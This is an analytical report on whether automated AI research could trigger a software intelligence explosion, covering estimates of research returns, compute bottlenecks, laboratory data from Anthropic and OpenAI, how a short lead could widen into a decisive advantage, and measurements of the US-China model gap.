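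If *r* is below 1, progress slows over time but can still be fast for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined. A leader could therefore gain a lot even if the loop later slows to a crawl.

### How researchers estimate *r*

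No laboratory has automated all of its research, so researchers estimate *r* from work done by people. They compare how much software efficiency and cumulative research effort grew over the same period. If efficiency rises ninefold while cumulative effort triples, *r* is 2, because 9 is 3 squared.

The best data Forethought found come from image recognition, where Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, which are less relevant to frontier AI, Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

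Forethought then made two large adjustments. Most of the estimates count only savings in computing power or data, so they miss new abilities and some improvements that developers make after the main training run. Forethought raised its range to between 1 and 4 to account for these. But developers made all this progress while getting more chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. With the number of chips fixed, Forethought's best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments rely on judgement, and the final range covers outcomes from progress that quickly dies out to progress that rapidly accelerates.

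Estimates for language models are no more precise, because nobody knows how fast their software is improving. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year. Putting these figures together gives very different values of *r*:

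| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r*, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 3.6 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts *r* exactly at the threshold. Ho's best guess would put *r* well above the threshold if research effort were the only cause of the progress, which he doubts.

### Whether chips would hold back AI researchers

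The formula for *r* assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of research, even if they have no more chips for their experiments. Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can later run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the number of researchers could grow enormously.

In the AI Futures Project's model, a workforce a thousand times larger speeds up research only 25-fold because chips are scarce, even though each AI researcher is as good as the best human ones. The organisation also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company considers compute more important.

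A rough calculation suggests that such a bottleneck could make it much harder for the loop to keep accelerating. If a thousandfold increase in researchers produces a 25-fold increase in speed, and the relationship is the same at every scale, each doubling of the workforce raises speed by 38%. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 1.38 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating only if *r* is above about 2.1, rather than 1.

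But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought notes that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. If doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many useful experiments, its research effort doubles and the threshold for *r* is again 1.

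Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from experiments on models of a fixed size, which need less compute every year. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, the experiments may grow as fast as efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training compute grows.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict results at large scale. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Ho adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same technique became very important for larger models.

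Automated researchers might also get more out of each experiment. They could find bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and analyse every result in more depth than people have time for. They could also concentrate on techniques that need little compute, such as better ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools. These savings in compute are plausible, but nobody has shown how large they would be.

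Training time could also slow the loop. The main training run of a frontier model can take several months, so a laboratory might have to wait that long for its next generation of AI researchers. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time, so each generation would arrive sooner than the last.

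### Progress that depends on scale or data

Chips may also have contributed to past software progress because some software improvements save more compute at larger scales. Ho discusses a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At a very small scale, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. With 30 times as much compute, its advantage grew to 26-fold. If the trend continued up to the size of recent frontier models, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold.

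Most of this advantage came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains from both grew as companies bought more chips, which could look like a steady stream of new discoveries in the statistics. If so, estimates of *r* attribute to researchers progress that came from larger training runs, and that progress would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

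The study has a serious limitation. The researchers had little compute and ran only small experiments, so they had to extrapolate their results over a 100,000-fold increase in scale, as Ho notes. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another interpretation of the findings, in which laboratories may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

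If much of the remaining progress came from better training data, as Ho thinks, the loop could continue more easily without extra chips, because AI can write training examples and build the simulated tasks that models practise on. Cunningham and colleagues also think producing this kind of data may be suitable for automation, whereas developers seem able to gain only once from filtering poor text out of the initial training data.

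Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent a runaway loop, though he sees a lot of room for disagreement. He argues that if large improvements were available without more training compute, people would probably have found them already. That argument is weaker if future AI systems are much better researchers than people, or if laboratories never had much reason to look for such improvements.

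### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI does much more of the work inside the laboratories than it did a year or two ago, according to their own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

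In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

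Tests with fixed goals are more objective. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its real models 52 times as fast.

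In a more open-ended project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and how to score the results. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

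Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 occasions when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but these results aren't evidence that its judgement is as good as theirs.

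In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI set this target itself and was the one to judge that it had been met.

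An OpenAI chart in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* shows that every category of research activity at the company has increased since the start of 2026. More activity does not necessarily mean more progress, because agents can run many experiments that lead nowhere. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays for its agents measures how much work the company gives them, not how many researchers they could replace.

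OpenAI's chief scientist appears to take the acceleration seriously. That same weekend, he warned that it was creating new dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His warning is evidence of what a well-informed insider believes, but outsiders can't use it to measure the acceleration.

OpenAI's use of compute may be more revealing. In July the company said the share of its research compute used by internal AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips is unlikely to do this unless it finds the tools valuable. But outsiders don't know the starting share, so the current share could still be small. Chips that run coding agents are also not available for experiments.

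### From work automated to speed gained

AI can do most of the work on a project without making it much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI writes the code four times as fast, the project takes 70 days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 60 days would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

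Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. The company now has Claude check proposed changes as well, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automating one step creates a reason to automate the next, but some steps may be much harder to automate than others.

People still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic argues that this need not slow progress much. Important new ideas, such as the transformer, are years apart, and between them researchers mostly make existing systems larger, find out what breaks and fix it. If AI does that work, each researcher can direct many more projects. This argument is persuasive for routine improvements, but a laboratory that can start ten times as many projects must choose among them better, especially if it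 has enough chips to run only a few.

Research also depends on chips, so a very large gain in researchers' productivity can produce only a modest gain for the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues reason that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers account for about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. At that share, making researchers four times as productive would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold. At OpenAI's ratio of six dollars on compute for every dollar on staff, the increase would be about 1.2-fold. Both figures assume that the shares of spending stay the same as AI improves.

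METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This estimate is more useful here than the figures on code because it measures improvement in the models themselves. But models can also improve faster because a company has more chips, staff or data, so AI research tools may explain only part of the acceleration.

In October 2026 Sarma and colleagues concluded that it was unclear how much AI was speeding up AI research. Laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. The last figure would help most in measuring the speedup, because it connects AI's work with better models.

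Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to fill these gaps. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers or more chips and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Running the same experiment with AI workers would cost less. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would cost even less. Even rough answers would show how much compute limits progress.

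### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

The formula for *r* describes a laboratory where AI does all the research. People still do much of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point on Epoch's index.

They assume that *r* is 1, so a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency has to bring at least 10% more research effort, or progress will slow unless the laboratory adds people or chips. A 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points to the index, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%.

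To estimate the actual increase, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers little or no help at the time of Sonnet 3.7 and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

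The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. It is based on staff's estimates of their own productivity and assumes that total research effort rises by as much as their productivity does. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on *r*. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. Anthropic's self-reported gains would then be enough to sustain the acceleration. So the paper's conclusion depends on its choice of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, one of the most disputed numbers in the field.

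In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that AI models will become central to AI development, but expects friction to increase as laboratories add agents and compute, because more of the work will be repetitive or wasted. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues also report signs that AI agents working alone on an algorithm quickly run out of easy improvements. This supports the sceptics, but it will matter less if AI gets better at finding new directions without people.

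Forecasters were sceptical too when METR surveyed them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. Most of the evidence from inside the laboratories has appeared since the survey.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is most likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. These skills also help AI to optimise algorithms, so the loop could continue even if AI improved slowly at work that is harder to check. The leader might then pull away in software but not in everything that matters to an economy or an army.

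Better models also bring in money for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation because it is slower, but it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. On their central estimate, a laboratory still needs more people or chips to keep accelerating, so AI researchers make a large supply of chips more valuable but do not replace it.

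## How a lead of months becomes a gap in capability

If AI systems take over all the research at an American laboratory while its closest Chinese rival is six months behind, the capability gap will depend on how much progress the American laboratory makes in those six months. The rival will still be six months behind if it can later make the same progress at the same speed.

### How much progress could fit into a year

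Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) estimates how fast the leader would improve its AI. The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software, which the paper defines to include algorithms, training data and better ways of using a finished model.

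They measure progress in years at the recent pace, when the effective compute behind AI models grew about tenfold a year. They attribute half of that progress to better software and half to more chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, software therefore has to improve six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of progress in one year.

The results depend mainly on three parameters:

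| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. Five human researchers guessed how much these AI researchers would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers ranged from twofold to 20-fold. The average implied a tenfold speed-up for software. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, eightfold, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easiest improvements before the AI researchers start work.

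Forethought estimates the returns to research by adjusting the figure for image recognition, much as it did in its earlier paper. It also allows for returns to worsen before AI takes over all the research, which lowers the median estimate from 1.7 to 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software can improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. AI training could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They expect efficiency to rise much further than that, because people spend little of their lives studying any one subject and biology restricts how brains can learn. In the simulation, *r* falls to zero as software approaches its limit, and progress stops.

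A less important fourth parameter, *p*, reflects the fact that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and share a fixed supply of chips. With it, the rule for successive doublings of software becomes:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Davidson and Houlden's median for *p* is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before, compared with 11% less without *p*.

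They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think a software intelligence explosion would probably fit at least three years' worth of such progress into one year, but they doubt it would fit ten. They rule out 30 unless AI research finds a radically new approach.

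The initial speed-up accounts for most of this result. Davidson and Houlden assume it is between twofold and 32-fold, with each doubling in that range equally likely. That gives a 60% chance that software starts out improving at least six times as fast as before, the speed needed for three years of progress in one. The chance of at least a 20-fold speed-up, needed for ten years of progress in one, is 17%. These figures are almost the same as the simulation's, so acceleration in some runs and slowing in others seem roughly to cancel out. The headline numbers therefore depend largely on the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden estimated from a few researchers' guesses and a simple model.

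They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Some of its simplifications work in opposite directions. A real company would keep buying chips, which would speed up its research, but it might also pause to check that its new systems were safe.

One critic objected that the 40-page paper made guesses look like evidence. For example, Forethought suggests that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and the critic asked why the factor could not be 300, or three million. Davidson conceded that the limits of software were more uncertain than the simulation allowed. When he raised the upper end of the range for those limits by a factor of a million, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of fitting in three years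 hardly changed, so that estimate depends less on the weakest guess.

### A follower on the same path

Davidson and Houlden modelled a single developer, so their results do not show what would happen to a rival. The examples below add a rival, but they are illustrative arithmetic, not forecasts.

Suppose the follower makes every advance exactly six months after the leader. At the normal pace, the follower is half a year of progress behind. If the leader makes three years of normal progress each year, the gap grows to 1.5 years of progress, and if it makes ten, the gap grows to five.

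OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's V3.2, released within ten days of each other in December 2025, scored 152.0 and 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, that 7.4-point difference is about half a year of progress. Five years of progress would be a gap of 75 points, about ten times as large.

The gap closes if the leader stops advancing. In the next table, the leader advances at the normal pace until month 0, makes three years of progress over the following 12 months, and then reaches a limit that neither side can pass.

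| Month | Leader's progress since month 0, in years | Follower's progress on the same scale | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The follower always reaches each level six months after the leader, but the capability gap triples and then disappears. If the leader returned to the normal pace in month 12 instead of stopping, the gap would shrink back to half a year of progress at that pace.

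In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the slip road three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but they still reach the motorway three seconds apart.

He then adds a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, to represent discoveries that everyone can use. If 90% of the leader's acceleration comes from public discoveries, the follower speeds up at nearly the same moment. The distance between them grows only slightly, and the follower covers it in much less time. If secret ideas put the leader six months ahead at the normal pace, that lead lasts only about 18 days when everyone moves ten times as fast.

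### A slower follower

Suppose the follower also begins to accelerate six months after the leader, but reaches only half the leader's speed. The leader again makes three years of progress in one year. By then, the follower has spent six months progressing at 1.5 times the normal rate, so it has made 0.75 years of progress and is 2.25 years behind. It needs two years in total to make the same three years of progress, so it finishes 18 months after the leader. The lag has tripled, and it would keep growing as long as both sides kept those speeds.

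A shortage of chips could slow a rival's progress. In Forethought's equations, research depends on the number of automated researchers and the compute for their experiments. A rival with the same software but only a third as many chips would run a third as many researchers and have a third as much compute for experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, it would progress about half as fast.

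The comparison depends on how much compute a single project can use, which may differ greatly from the national total. The AI Futures Project estimated OpenAI's share of the world's advanced AI compute at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. With those shares, the same extension of the equations implies that DeepSeek would move at between a quarter and two-fifths of OpenAI's speed. China would narrow the difference if it pooled its chips, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where one national project gets about 10% of the world's compute.

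The table below compares four possible followers. Each starts half a year of progress behind a leader that then makes three years of progress in one year.

| What the follower does | Capability gap when the leader finishes | Time until the follower reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at the same moment, because the advances are public | 0.5 years of progress | 2 months |
| Accelerates just as much, six months later | 1.5 years of progress | 6 months |
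| Accelerates to half the leader's speed, six months later | 2.25 years of progress | 18 months |
| Never accelerates | 2.5 years of progress | 30 months |

If the leader makes faster progress, the capability gap widens for a time, unless its advances are public from the start. The time lag grows only if the follower also takes longer than the leader did to make the same advances, because it has fewer inputs or cannot copy what the leader has done. Anthropic's proposed limits on chips and distillation would create both conditions.

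The size of the capability gap at the end of the first year is a poor guide to how long the gap will last. At that point, a follower that reaches half the leader's speed is almost as far behind as one that never accelerates, but it catches up a year sooner.

A head start also matters little if the follower has more inputs. A follower that started six months late but moved twice as fast would catch up just as the leader completed its three years of progress. China's faster construction of power stations, which worries Aschenbrenner, would therefore matter even if American laboratories automated their research first.

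### Whether a temporary gap is enough

A follower on the same path catches up when the leader runs out of improvements, unless the leader has already used its advantage to stop the follower or to gain something the follower cannot copy. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both had this use of a lead in mind. The case that a leader could do this does not depend on a sudden leap in AI, as Kokotajlo argued in 2019.

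He noted that new kinds of warship had repeatedly made the best existing fleets obsolete, and that iron steamships did this to the fleets of 1850 within about a decade. He thought that several times in the previous 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in this gradual kind of takeoff.

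Kokotajlo also expected the lead to survive long enough to matter. Leaks and spying depend on people, so they would not speed up 100 times along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still took four more years to build its own bomb. He added that a leading company could live on its investors' money for several years, so it would not have to sell products that rivals could study.

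He later withdrew part of this argument. In his original model, the leader kept its discoveries secret and used them to make more, so its stock of secret ideas grew faster than anyone else's. He had treated that growing stock as a growing lead in time. But as the two cars show, the time lag stays fixed if both sides follow the same path, and it shrinks if they share most of their progress. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called this "a strong automatic force" against a decisive advantage when many projects contribute to progress.

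Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead could be decisive. He thought a company responsible for 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he replied that it might. If it does, his correction weakens his conclusion less, because the lead in ideas grows even when the follower stays exactly six months behind.

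Christiano doubted that a small group could outpace everyone else, but he agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time if technological progress accelerated.

The military history is less persuasive than it first appears. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 travelling back to fight the world of 1910, but another commenter pointed out that its army would have lost the foreign trade it depended on. A country whose AI was six months ahead of its rival's would likewise have to fight with the factories, fuel and weapons it already had. Its AI might help it design better weapons in weeks, but it would still have to build them before its rival had equally good AI.

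### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also make its advantage permanent without fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. It can invest its output in more AI and robots, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. A modest lead in size would then keep growing until one country produced nearly everything.

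Trade complicates this because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If everyone else had similar AI and traded freely, their combined economy would be larger and grow faster. The United States would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks it could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise might take the United States to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

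Davidson is more convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's inventions. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Foreign factories would build many of the new robots, and engineers there could take them apart. He therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying, which would cost its own companies sales. He considers it most likely that a group of allied countries would do this to authoritarian rivals by extending existing controls on AI chips.

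Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as usual, foreign engineers would still reverse-engineer its products at human speed, so each product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing because copiers start with more clues.

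Kokotajlo and Davidson were picturing different followers. Kokotajlo's had much weaker AI, or none. Davidson accepted that if events moved as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lag could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. The leader might then have 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast, and the follower might be too slow to copy anything useful. But once the software intelligence explosion ended, the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still needed years to multiply, the follower would have time to catch up.

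Kokotajlo expected the growth in factories and robots to begin before the growth in software ended. He thought a country with a six-month lead could by then own more than half of the world's useful productive capacity and cut off its rivals. He suggested Israel as an example, but withdrew one version in which the United States had more than ten times as much compute as Israel, because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly.

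Companies that control an essential technology could also limit what the leader gained from a short head start. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson pointed out that it could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with the follower. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its suppliers or steal its data. Each is possible, but a leader only six months ahead would have to succeed quickly.

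To match the rest of the world's productive capacity within a six-month lag, the leader would have to double its factories, machines and power supply in less than four months. This rough estimate assumes that the leader starts with a quarter of the world's capacity and everyone else's stays the same, so the leader must triple its own, which takes about 1.6 doublings. In recent history, countries have taken about 30 years to double their output. Davidson agreed that the leader could outgrow the world if its physical capital doubled in less than three months soon after the software intelligence explosion, but thought it hard to know whether this would happen. An 18-month lag would allow almost a year for each doubling, so a longer lag would make a permanent lead easier to achieve.

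## Whether the gap between US and Chinese models has been widening

Most measurements showed the gap between American and Chinese models holding steady or shrinking until early autumn 2026. If automated research were already compounding the American lead, the gap should have widened during the year. By late November, however, one widely used index showed a large American lead, and some leading Chinese companies were delaying their next models.

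### What the measurements show

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like Epoch AI's index, its scores take account of how hard each task is. CAISI assumes that a model's odds of solving a task depend only on how far its ability exceeds the task's difficulty:

odds of solving a task = e^(ability − difficulty)

CAISI converts these abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In April, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, the time since OpenAI had released GPT-5, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's model.

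The next leading Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did better. It was released in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cybersecurity, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the gap was shrinking. In July 2026 it estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. For most of 2025 its estimate had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

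Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compares models' scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. It found that the best Chinese models scored 6% below the best American ones in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). By October the difference was 3% (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had already described the gap as "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*).

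The figures for late November are less favorable to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, on the Capabilities Index | 3 months, 7 points |
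| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, in five subjects | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January, on the Capabilities Index | 4 months, 8 points |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench | 6% |
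| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in NDTV | Leading open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model on LiveBench | 3% |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
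| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

Only measurements made in the same way can show a trend. The gap narrowed on CAISI's, AISI's and Bloomberg Intelligence's measures. Epoch AI's figure for the lag of open-weight models rose slightly, from three months to four. Its latest figure for Chinese models, six to seven months, is close to their average lag of seven months since 2023.

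In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but noted that the gap on Artificial Analysis's index had stayed roughly constant. It also suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda. CAISI does work for the US government, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its next evaluation was more favourable to China.

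*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes Tsinghua University's Zhang Yaqin as saying that China trailed the US by two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and by two to three months afterwards. Both figures fall outside the range in Epoch AI's data, where the lag since 2023 has been between four and 14 months.

### Why a gap of 3% can also be half a year

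A percentage gap does not show how long the follower will take to close it. GPT-5.2 led DeepSeek's V3.2 by 7.4 points on Epoch AI's index, which was about half a year of progress but only 5% of GPT-5.2's score. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 14%.

Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test matters:

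| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Three school mathematics competitions, average | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two models would appear equal on the mathematics alone, but Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high on PortBench. The measured gap will therefore be smaller when the average gives more weight to easy tests, and it will shrink as more of the tests become easy, even if the follower is no closer to catching up.

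Small differences in testing can change scores by as much as the gap between US and Chinese models. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap in October came from LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the figure describes China's best result better than its average one.

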